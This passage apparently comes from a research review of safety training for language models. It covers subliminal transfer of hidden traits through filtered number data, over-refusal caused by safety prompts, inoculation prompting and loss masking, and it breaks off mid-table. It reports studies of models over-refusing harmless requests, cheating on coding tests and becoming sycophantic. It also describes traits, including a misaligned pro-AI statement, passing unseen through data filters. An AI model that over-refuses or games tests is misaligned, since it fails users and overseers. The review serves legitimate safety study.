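Two other explanations concern the training data. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed one of them, token entanglement. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, trace it to a limit on how a language model scores its next token. The model computes a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers and gives each token $v$ the score $u_v\cdot h$, where $u_v$ is a vector belonging to that token. The vocabulary has many more tokens than $h$ has dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Moving $h$ toward the vector for "owl" also raises the score of any token whose vector points in a similar direction, such as "087". The owl-loving teacher therefore writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" becomes more likely to say "owl". Putting "087" in a model's prompt can also make it favor owls.

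Schrodi and colleagues studied divergence tokens, the points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Usually, the preceding text largely determines the next token. Occasionally, several continuations are about equally plausible, and the system prompt can affect which one the teacher chooses.

Two of their experiments distinguish between these explanations. Students still acquired the trait when the training data contained no entangled tokens, so entanglement cannot be the whole cause. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss mostly removed the transfer. This second result is less informative than it looks, because almost any explanation would predict it. Divergence tokens are where an owl teacher's data differ from a cat teacher's, so a student can't learn which teacher it had without them.

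Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-loving teacher often named the cat as an animal they loved but never as one they hated. Entanglement also has trouble explaining this result, because if training merely made the word "cat" more likely, students should name cats as their least favorite animal too.

Divergence tokens may help explain why the same method transmits one trait and not another. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, while a preference for eagles transferred better when the teacher sampled more randomly. The researchers suspect this depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. But knowing which tokens carry the signal doesn't explain how training on a few unusual digits leads a student to prefer an animal.

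### A prompt as a direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of how traits are transmitted in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to shift its behavior toward a trait. Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's prompt works largely like such a vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one by itself.

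They measured both vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Write $h_0(s,x)$ for the original model's activations with system prompt $s$ and request $x$, and $h_S$ for the trained student's. The vectors are the average differences

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],\qquad v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}},x)-h_0(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

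The teacher's vector is the prompt's average effect on the original model, and the student's shift is the effect of training on the student. The requests $x$ are the same number prompts used for training. The student's shift became increasingly aligned with the teacher's vector during training. For a student whose teacher had a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

Alignment alone would not show that the vectors cause anything, so Blank and colleagues intervened on each of them.

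| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes the numbers | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Teacher's | Use it instead of the prompt while the teacher writes the numbers | Students acquire the trait |
| Student's | Reset the student's activations along it to the original model's | More than half of the trait disappears |
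| Student's | Add it to the original model without any training | The original model shows the trait much more often |

The vectors are therefore largely necessary and largely sufficient, but they don't account for everything. Blank and colleagues measured how much better the original model predicted the cat-loving teacher's numbers with the cat prompt than without it. Adding the teacher's vector at one position in the text recovered only about 32% of that improvement.

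The same mechanism also passed on speaking styles. Students trained only on numbers from a teacher with a pirate prompt introduced themselves as pirates. The student of a teacher that favored haiku answered a question about a river in three lines of verse. Speaking styles are closer to a safety prompt's tone than a favorite animal is.

Other experiments support the idea. Morgulis and Hewitt added a vector to particular layers of the teacher, and the student's activations shifted along that vector most strongly near the same layers. When they subtracted the vector, the student's shift generally reversed. Amjith and colleagues averaged a student's change over text tokens to get one constant vector. Adding that vector to the original model moved its representations of unrelated images toward the trait about twice as far as training had.

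### Predicting which traits pass

If students learn a vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each animal, they added the teacher's vector to the original Qwen model and recorded the highest rate at which the model then named the animal. They also trained a student on the teacher's numbers and recorded how often it named the animal. Animals with a higher rate in one test tended to have a higher rate in the other (a correlation of 0.752).

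The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the original model name the animal, and the students didn't learn those preferences either. The peacock vector worked well, but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data. After ten, it named peacocks about as often as the model with the vector did. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, gave similar results.

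This is good evidence because the prediction could easily have failed, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Some animals may be easier for a model to prefer, in which case any intervention, including steering and training, would work better for them.

A more serious complication is that failure to transfer doesn't mean the data lack the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, draw a consequence from the loss used in context distillation. They keep the model's weights fixed and vary the system prompt $s$ instead. With $s^{*}$ for the teacher's actual prompt, the loss is

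$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

It is lowest when $s=s^{*}$, and under mild conditions no other prompt gives as low a value. So with enough unfiltered numbers, one can in principle identify the whole prompt, not just its general direction.

Hu and colleagues searched for a system prompt that made the teacher's numbers probable, and in most runs they found one that named the right animal. This worked even for two Llama models whose students barely changed after ordinary training. They then made training more like learning a prompt, either by adding 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the vectors that represent its input tokens. With either change, the Llama students acquired the trait. The 16-animal test therefore predicts what a student will learn from one training recipe,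 and a student trained another way may learn more from the same data.

The student's system prompt also affects how often a hidden trait appears. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes Qwen students trained on a cat-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's default system prompt. The students mentioned cats in 39.0% of answers with that prompt, 2.6% with no system prompt, and 1.0% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Switching on the trained part of the network only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. The student apparently learns to add its vector at tokens it saw throughout training. If hidden caution works the same way, it might weaken when a customer replaces the default system prompt, while refusals the student learned from visible examples might persist.

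### Why other models do not pick it up

According to Blank and colleagues, a steering vector has two kinds of effect. Some effects carry meaning, such as mentions of cats, and a filter can remove them. Others reflect quirks in how one model represents cats, and these remain in the numbers after filtering. Only a model with the same quirks can reconstruct the vector from these remaining effects.

Their experiments fit this explanation. When the teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, the student named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. In students of four other sizes from the Qwen2.5 family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points, so belonging to the same family was not enough to transmit the preference. Passing numbers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction did not produce the intended preferences either. Adding OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo made it worse at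 predicting Qwen's numbers. But when two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, were each given their own vectors, each became better at predicting the other's numbers.

A developer who trains a small student on a large safety-prompted teacher's outputs would therefore have less reason to worry about this channel than one who distills a model into itself. This does not hold for ordinary prose, which transmitted caution between model families in Tang and Yen's experiment.

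### Is LoRA necessary?

The sharpest dispute is over how much of the network the student trains. The rank of a LoRA update limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. For cats, it peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.2% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, a result Blank and colleagues also found in three models.

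Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results from GPT models that they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These results show that the effect isn't confined to small open models. OpenAI does not disclose whether the service uses LoRA, so the results don't establish whether the effect needs low-rank training.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, by Feng, Springer and colleagues, largely resolved the question in November 2026. The earlier comparison had used the same learning rate, or step size, for every rank, although the lowest ranks need much larger steps. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared and transfer fell as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait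 strongly.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, excluding rates that made the student incoherent. Their figures therefore show how strong transfer can become, but don't measure its strength in a typical training run. They are enough to refute the claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, but not the observation that LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce.

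Their explanation is regularization, meaning any constraint that favors simple changes to a model. A student can fit a small set of numbers by memorizing them, but a student that can change little, or that has to fit many different examples, does better by learning the one simple change that produced them all. Consistent with this, penalizing the size of the update made rank-256 students acquire the trait about as strongly as rank-8 students did without the penalty. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times strengthened the trait much less than adding new sequences did. A developer who keeps updates small to limit side effects could therefore make hidden traits more likely to transfer.

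### Does the optimizer matter?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same step size, while Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with Adam but not with SGD, even when both reached a similar training loss.

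Blank and colleagues traced the difference between SGD and Adam to the gradients. The teacher's data push the student along the teacher's vector only weakly, though consistently. A small share of the LoRA weights have very large gradients, which dominate the updates under SGD. Adam scales these gradients down, so the weak push can accumulate. When the researchers gave SGD a separate, fixed step size for each weight, copied from an earlier run with Adam, the trait transferred. It still transferred when they froze the weights with the smallest step sizes and used a single step size for all the others.

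Other researchers did get transfer with SGD, as the table shows. "Steered" means the teacher had a vector added to its activations instead of being given a prompt.

| Study | Teacher | Transfer with full fine-tuning | Transfer with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | No | No |
| *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* | Prompted | No | Yes |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | Yes | Yes |
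| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | With 500,000 examples, not with 25,800 | With 100,000 examples, not with 10,000 repeated |

Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce the second study's success with SGD and could not. Feng and colleagues found that SGD needed a much larger learning rate and many more distinct examples, so a study could easily miss the effect by using too low a rate or too few examples. This could reconcile most of the results in the table. It also fits the theorem, which concerns plain gradient descent and guarantees the direction of a step but not a noticeable result.

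For safety distillation, the amount and kind of training probably matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A full fine-tune on a few thousand sampled answers would probably pass on less of a hidden trait than a low-rank adapter trained on hundreds of thousands. This is an extrapolation from results on number sequences, and Feng and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the same relationships hold for on-policy self-distillation.

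### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a broader explanation that doesn't require a teacher to write anything. They start from the observation that a model's log probabilities have a fairly simple structure. For a system prompt $s$, request $p$ and response $r$,

$$\log P(r\mid s,p)\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle,$$

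where $\psi$ turns each request and response into a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers, $\phi$ does the same for each system prompt, and the brackets denote their inner product. This is why they call the account log-linear. Writing $\varnothing$ for no system prompt, the effect of the prompt on one response is

$$\log P(r\mid s,p)-\log P(r\mid p)\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)\rangle.$$

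Most responses aren't about the prompt's subject, but nearly all of them correlate with the prompt slightly, positively or negatively. A dataset in which the correlations are mostly positive pushes the student in the prompt's direction, though no single example shows it. Context distillation produces such a dataset automatically, because the teacher samples its answers with the prompt in place. On average, the prompt raises the log-probability of those answers by the KL divergence between the prompted and unprompted models, which is never negative.

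An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of distinct data matters. Suppose each example pushes the student 0.02 units toward the trait on average, plus a random push with a typical size of 1. Over 1,000 examples, the consistent part adds up to 20 and the random part to about 32, so the random part obscures the trait. Over 100,000 examples, the consistent part is 2,000 and the random part only about 316. Repeating the first 1,000 examples 100 times multiplies both parts by 100, so the trait stays just as hard to detect. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' findings on repetition, though they attribute them to memorization.

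Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea by selecting data from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. They scored each pair by how much a chosen system prompt would favor the preferred answer over the rejected one, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Pairs selected using a prompt to answer in Spanish contained no Spanish, but a student trained on them answered in Spanish. Students trained on selected data also adopted the persona of an evil ruler.

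Unlike the owl numbers, these selections worked on students from other model families. Hu and colleagues confirmed this with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000, and the selected pairs made students from several families more sycophantic than randomly chosen pairs did. This may be because different models relate the many subjects in human-readable text to a prompt in similar ways.

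Safety training often filters the answers a model is trained on, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the safety score slightly favored caution in general, filtering could in principle concentrate many weak correlations with caution in the data, even if each selected answer was sensible. Nobody seems to have tested this for safety filters.

### Tone may travel more easily than rules

These findings suggest, but do not establish, that a safety prompt's general tone could pass unseen to a student more easily than its specific rules. A steering vector is an average over requests, and "Be very careful" may push the model in roughly the same direction whatever the user asks, so one vector could capture most of that instruction's effect. Blank and colleagues cite earlier research that isolated a single direction for refusal, which makes this more plausible.

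A policy with many clauses affects the model differently on different requests. One clause may call for refusing to give a recipe for poisonous gas, and another for answering a question about the symptoms of exposure. If the first clause moves the model one unit toward refusing and the second moves it one unit toward helping, the two effects average to zero. On unrelated requests neither clause applies, so only the policy's general effects remain, such as making the model sound formal or wary.

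Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments suggest the same. A prompt that instilled a specific statement in the teacher, such as "AI is superior to humans", did not transmit it to students through numbers, but a vector trained to produce the statement made it measurably more probable in students. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, students of cat-hating teachers mostly picked up the subject of cats without the hatred. A student of a safety-prompted teacher might likewise become more inclined to bring up danger without learning what to do about it.

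The log-linear account suggests that a detailed policy could in principle be transmitted too, given enough varied data, because it represents any prompt as a vector, however many clauses the prompt has, and lets the effect vary with the request. Dubiński and colleagues have already found that one simple rule was transmitted, in an experiment with women's names and answers in French. Feng and colleagues suspect that complex traits need higher ranks than simple ones.

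An experiment could test the inference directly with four system prompts of equal length. The first would contain a general request for caution but no rules. The second would give ten arbitrary rules in a neutral tone, such as declining questions about tides but answering questions about ocean currents. The third would combine the two, and the fourth would be neutral. Copies of one model would write number sequences under each prompt, and students starting from that same model would train on the filtered sequences, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning on small and large datasets. A second set of students would train on the teachers' full probabilities.

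Researchers would then measure tone by counting hedges and refusals on borderline requests, and measure rules with pairs of questions that differ only in whether a rule applies. They would also add each teacher's vector to the untrained model and run the same tests, to learn beforehand which effects a single vector can produce. If tone transfers more easily than rules, the cautious teacher's students should hedge and refuse more, while the rule-following teacher's students should respond the same way to questions about tides and currents. If the rule-following teacher's students instead decline questions about tides and answer those about currents, detailed rules can also transfer through unrelated data.

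## Choosing the prompts, instructions and answers to train on

Before training, a developer chooses which requests to use, what instructions to give the teacher, what to leave in the student's context and which answers to keep. Each choice affects how many of the safety prompt's side effects the student learns.

### Harmful requests and their harmless neighbors

A student trained only on refusals can easily learn to refuse harmless requests too. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation, using about 40,000 such requests and no harmless ones. They generated the refusals by instructing the original model to refuse, as in ThinkSafe. Unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 2% to 74%.

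To fix this, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. On the harmless requests, the loss keeps the student close to the original model. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force had in carrying out a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would want a model to help with both, and the researchers describe the boundary between harmless and harmful requests as a choice for each deployment.

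The test used 1,539 new pairs, each with one harmless and one harmful request. Adding about 5,000 harmless requests to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests in these pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The student therefore refused 443 fewer harmless requests and 64 fewer harmful ones. Part of this success may come from the wording, because in the published examples the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command to argue for something. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training data, so they would not show whether the student had simply learned to refuse commands.

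The improvement was also mostly limited to the subject of the pairs. In another comparison, the harmless requests cut refusals in the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left XSTest refusals at 13.2%. A student based on DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. A developer would probably need pairs for every sensitive subject in the policy. For example, the developer could pair a question about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia with a request for a way to produce the gas.

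For broader coverage, the researchers generated about 12,000 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, in 18 types such as figurative language and historical events. Training on them reduced refusals on XSTest. But ten of the types match the ten categories of harmless requests in XSTest, so the test may overstate the benefit.

### Writing requests from the policy

A developer with a new policy may have no suitable requests at all. In PolicyAlign, Wu and colleagues have a strong model read the policy and write requests that would violate it, varying the kind of violation, its severity and the wording. Some of these requests are poor, and the student already handles others safely, so a filter selects the most useful ones. Let $y_S$ be the student's answer without the policy and $y_T$ the teacher's answer with it. Each request gets the score

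$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|y_S|}\log p_S(y_S\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_T|}\log p_S(y_T\mid x).$$

The score is high when the student assigns a much higher per-token probability to its own answer than to the teacher's. PolicyAlign trains on the highest-scoring requests.

Qwen2.5-7B resisted 87.6% of WildJailbreak attacks when trained on requests chosen by the filter, compared with 74.1% when trained on the same number chosen at random. On another set of attacks, the shares were 84.2% and 72.0%. The model answered about as many harmless XSTest requests either way.

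The score measures any change the policy makes, including changes in style. If teacher and student both warn about bleach fumes, but the teacher first apologizes in words the student would rarely use, the apology raises the score. The filter could therefore favor requests where the policy has strong side effects. Wu and colleagues did not check for this, though the stable XSTest result suggests that it did not cause much over-refusal.

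PolicyAlign also worked with policies for law, finance and medicine. In finance, the original model answered 99.9% of harmless requests, the PolicyAlign student 99.3%, and a student fine-tuned on safe sample answers 85.6%. In medicine, accuracy on exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3% with PolicyAlign and to 46.0% with fine-tuning.

After each training step, PolicyAlign moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the student's, which could reinforce a repeated phrase. General safety training lasts only 50 steps, so the final teacher is a weighted average in which the original model still counts for about 60%. That share would shrink in a longer run, giving less protection against this reinforcement.

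### Searching for a teacher's instruction

The teacher's instruction has to make it safer than the student, or the student has nothing to learn from it. For their method, OPSA, Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests on which an instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. For an instruction $c$ and $n$ harmful requests,

$$\text{TFR}(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)\text{ is unsafe and }f(c,x_i)\text{ is safe}\big],$$

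where $f$ gives the frozen model's answer when it always picks the most probable token, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions that varied in strictness, length, framing, the style of refusal they called for, and whether they listed loopholes to close. To check that the flip rate predicts training results, they trained students with three of these. The table shows averages for Qwen3-1.7B over runs with different amounts of harmless data. WildBenign is the harmless part of the WildJailbreak dataset.

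| Instruction to the teacher | Flip rate (%) | Harmful answers after training, HarmBench (%) | Harmless requests refused, XSTest (%) | Harmless requests refused, WildBenign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never comply, and refuse silently | 19.0 | 41.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Refuse in one short sentence, with no information | 58.0 | 15.9 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Refuse briefly, with no safer version and no discussion | 66.3 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 19.0 |

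Higher flip rates led to safer students in all three models tested. Fu and colleagues write that over-refusal did not increase correspondingly, but their figures contradict this. Between the weakest instruction and the two stronger ones, WildBenign refusals rose from 0.3% to about 24% in one model and from 4% to about 17% in another. The rates varied widely between runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

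The flip rate doesn't cover harmless requests, and it counts a curt refusal the same as a useful warning. It also depends on how unsafe the model was initially. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to only 36% of HarmBench requests, so no instruction could flip many more than that. A developer should therefore use the rate to compare instructions for one model, and also count how often the student refuses harmless requests after a short trial run with each instruction.

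For harmless requests, OPSA gives the teacher a different instruction, which says that the request is safe and that the teacher must answer completely and accurately, without refusing or adding safety disclaimers. This directly counters the usual side effects, but it could also suppress a useful warning if someone labels a question about bleach harmless. The method needs a label for every request. The student sees neither the label nor the instruction, so it has to work out from the request how to behave.

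Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes on the model's own filtered answers, and with SafeChain, whose answers come from a larger model. These averages over five models are calculated from their results.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused, XSTest (%) | Harmless requests refused, WildBenign (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 54.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
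| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

OPSA made the models safest and almost entirely preserved their reasoning. It caused less over-refusal than ThinkSafe on WildBenign, except in Qwen3-1.7B, where the refusal rate was 20.8% with OPSA and 7.6% with ThinkSafe. But the original models hardly ever refused these requests, so even an instruction not to refuse did not prevent over-refusal. The comparison doesn't show how much that instruction helped, because the two methods also train on different answers and use different losses.

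### What a demand for brief refusals may teach

The instruction that OPSA selected forbids the teacher to offer "a safer or educational version" and ends, "Respond with a brief, clear refusal only." If the teacher received this instruction with a request to make poisonous gas, it would refuse without mentioning that the fumes can kill. A student that imitates this teacher learns to refuse, but also to be brief and to withhold explanations and safe alternatives. It might then give curt answers to questions about household accidents too. Fu and colleagues did not measure the length or usefulness of refusals, and the harm classifier they used would accept a one-line refusal.

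Liu and colleagues similarly warn that refusal instructions cause large shifts in style. The most direct evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose teacher was given a safety constitution. Its answers became shorter, less varied and more like refusals, even without a demand for brevity. The student then shifted from reasoned explanations toward short, formulaic answers. Judges preferred its answers to the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

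Counting refusals would not have revealed this loss. On VLGuard, another safety benchmark, the student's compliance with safe requests rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.6%, but its answers apparently contained less content.

Wen and colleagues also measured how many words the student's answers shared with the constitution. The overlap was at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the student was not reciting the text. But the answers may still have referred to the missing constitution, because a short phrase such as "according to the policy above" would barely change this measure.

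They explain the loss of helpfulness with a geometric model in which safety and expressiveness are two directions in a space of possible answers. If the directions were at right angles, a push toward safety would leave expressiveness alone. Otherwise, with $\rho$ for the cosine of the angle between them, a pure push toward safety gives

$$\text{change in expressiveness}=\rho\times\text{gain in safety}.$$

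If $\rho$ is −0.5, each unit of safety gained reduces expressiveness by half a unit. The negative $\rho$ is an assumption of the model, with no explanation given. A simpler explanation for the lost expressiveness is that the teacher wrote short answers and the student copied them.

### Retraining the teacher first

The remedy proposed by Wen and colleagues, Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation (COPSD), changes the teacher before it teaches anyone. They fine-tune it on two kinds of examples, with the constitution in its context for both:

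1. Ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, so that the teacher learns to keep its usual style while reading the constitution.
2. Safety requests with answers that stronger models wrote under the constitution. The original model rewrites these answers, and the researchers sample them to match its usual lengths.

The retrained teacher then scores the student's answers. For general tasks, the researchers remove the constitution from the teacher's context. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

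| Version | Preferred to the original for safety (%) | Preferred to the original for helpfulness (%) | VLGuard, compliance with safe requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Self-distillation with the constitution | 64.5 | 25.0 | 96.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Distillation from a teacher retrained without the constitution | 62.1 | 62.7 | 94.0 |
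| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 94.8 |

The fourth row is a control, because its teacher also learned from improved answers but never saw the constitution. COPSD did much better, so its gains here do not come only from the stronger models' answers. For another model, InternVL-3.5-8B, the two methods were about equally helpful and COPSD was only a few points safer.

The examples in the model's own words were important for general ability. Without them, the student's score on a visual mathematics test fell from 72.7% to 64.6%. Retraining the teacher for five passes through the data instead of two cut the student's safety preference rate from 77.8% to 55.7%, so too much retraining can do harm.

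### Asking the student for the unwanted trait

Context distillation removes the teacher's instruction so that the student has to learn its effects. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction to the student's context during training, telling it to show an unwanted trait, and leaves the answers unchanged. The developer removes this instruction when the model is in use, and the student then shows the trait less strongly than if it had trained on the same answers without the instruction.

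In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to its context during training, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the student. In the earlier disclaimer example, the student starts at 5% and the teacher at 30%. If an instruction raises the student's rate to 28%, the student has only 2 points left to learn, so its weights need to change less. As evidence, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, and then found that the instruction "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against learning to respond in Spanish.

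The method also reduced the broad misalignment that can follow from training on insecure code, while the model still learned to write such code. In a small experiment on subliminal learning, training GPT-4.1 on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher raised the rate at which it named owls from about 10% to 25%. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one saying the model hated them, but an instruction to love birds did not. A developer who cannot name a hidden trait precisely may therefore be unable to inoculate against it.

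A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), reports similar results for cheating on coding tests, toxic replies, flattery and reliance on a misleading cue. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the trait before training tended to prevent it better (correlations from 0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, the original model did not follow the instructions, so they did not draw out the trait.

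In their experiment closest to the side effects of a safety prompt, they trained a model on answers that praised users and confirmed their correct solutions. Including instructions to praise the user in training reduced the praise, but most of these instructions did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong solutions. Instructions that said the user was correct were better at preventing that agreement. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

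Inoculation doesn't remove a trait completely. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are evil" to bring misalignment back in the models trained on insecure code, and even "You write secure code" brought some of it back. Early experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. One of their models also became more willing to follow harmful instructions. Both groups tested only fine-tuning on fixed answers, so their results may not hold for on-policy self-distillation.

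Neither group tried the method on over-refusal, disclaimers or other side effects of a safety prompt. A developer could test it by training a student on safety-prompted answers with an instruction such as "You add a safety disclaimer to every answer", then removing the instruction when the student is used. An instruction to refuse too much would be riskier, because the student might also fail to learn the refusals the policy requires. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn to write in capital letters less well. The developer would also need to train a second student with an irrelevant instruction, to check whether any benefit comes just from changing the prompt between training and use. The test should also include customers' system prompts that mention caution, since these could bring the disclaimers back.

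### Which answers to keep

The last choice is which of the teacher's answers to train on. López-Ávila and colleagues kept an answer to a harmful request only if a classifier labeled it a refusal. After one attempt per request, 19.9% of the requests had no usable answer. Dropping them would remove the requests that the model was most likely to answer, which may be the most important ones to train on. Repeated attempts with a sterner instruction reduced the share to 0.2%. But the answers to the requests that needed more attempts may then show the sterner instruction's side effects most strongly.

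The researchers also tried reusing general-purpose refusals from other requests to fill in missing answers. This is easy, but it gives the student more refusals that do not discuss the request. Kim and Kim's experiments with rationales suggest that it is better to keep answers that name the problem with the request.

For harmless requests, the model's own answers are usually the better choice. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from a larger model with Qwen3-8B's own verified answers, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. The model gave slightly more unsafe answers. Changing the random seed could shift XSTest refusals by up to 8 points, so the second comparison is more convincing. The new answers had also passed a check that the old ones had not, which may explain some of the improvement.

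A filter that keeps only refusals would discard a plain warning about toxic fumes, even if the warning followed the policy. The filters in ThinkSafe and Llama 2 check only for safety, so they can keep a useful warning, but neither corrects the teacher's tendency to refuse when it could give another safe answer.

In principle, a developer could correct that preference by sampling the safe answers again, with weights proportional to

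$$\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_T(y\mid x,c)},$$

the probability of the answer without the safety prompt divided by its probability with the prompt. In the earlier ThinkSafe example, the instruction made a refusal 6 times as likely and a useful warning twice as likely. The weights are then 1/6 and 1/2, which makes the two equally common again. None of these studies tried this. With long answers the ratio can vary enormously, so a few samples might dominate the training data unless the developer capped the weights.

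## Restricting what the training loss teaches

Even well-chosen answers reflect teacher behaviors that the safety policy doesn't call for, and the ordinary distillation loss trains the student to reduce every difference between its predictions and the teacher's. A developer can keep the same requests and teacher but change the loss to ignore some differences or penalize unwanted ones.

### Training on about 2% of the tokens

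Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of token positions carry over 80% of the KL divergence. Of those positions, 71.0% are irrelevant to safety, and these account for 51.7% of the divergence within the group. In response, they designed EOPSA to compute the loss only where the difference between student and teacher appears to concern safety. EOPSA compares the student's most probable next token with the teacher's and assigns the position to one of six classes.

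| Class | Difference between student and teacher | Example (student → teacher) | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Only the teacher turns away from complying | "First" → "But" | Yes |
| Intent | The teacher examines the request instead of carrying it out | "start" → "consider" | Yes |
| Risk | At least one token is a word about harm or refusal | "user" → "safety" | Yes |
| Function | Both tokens are punctuation or grammatical words | "on" → "or" | No |
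| Consistent | Same token, different confidence | "want" → "want" | No |
| Other | Any other change of wording | "approach" → "handle" | No |

The classes depend on word lists. Before training, a language model such as GPT-4o builds the lists for one family of models by sorting token pairs from a separate set of harmful requests. The pivot list for Qwen models includes "but", "however" and "wait".

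The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EOPSA}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim p_S}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{\min(|y|,L)} m_t\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for the first three classes and 0 for the others, $N$ is the number of positions the mask keeps (or 1 if there are none), and $L$ is the maximum length of the student's answer. The mask keeps about 2% of the tokens. During training, these tokens accounted for only 7.3% of the total divergence, although the earlier measurement implies roughly 39%. Perhaps the student learns to match the teacher on these tokens first.

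The length limit $L$ guards against unreliable corrections from the teacher. If a student has already written half a recipe for poisonous gas, even a teacher with a safety prompt may continue it. Liu and colleagues measure this with the teacher rescue rate, the share of the student's unfinished answers that the teacher can complete safely. Every 50 steps, they measure the rate for openings of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and set $L$ to the longest length with a rate of at least 75%.

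The table compares EOPSA with ordinary on-policy self-distillation on the same amount of data. The refusal rates also include answers with unwarranted safety warnings.

| Model and training | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
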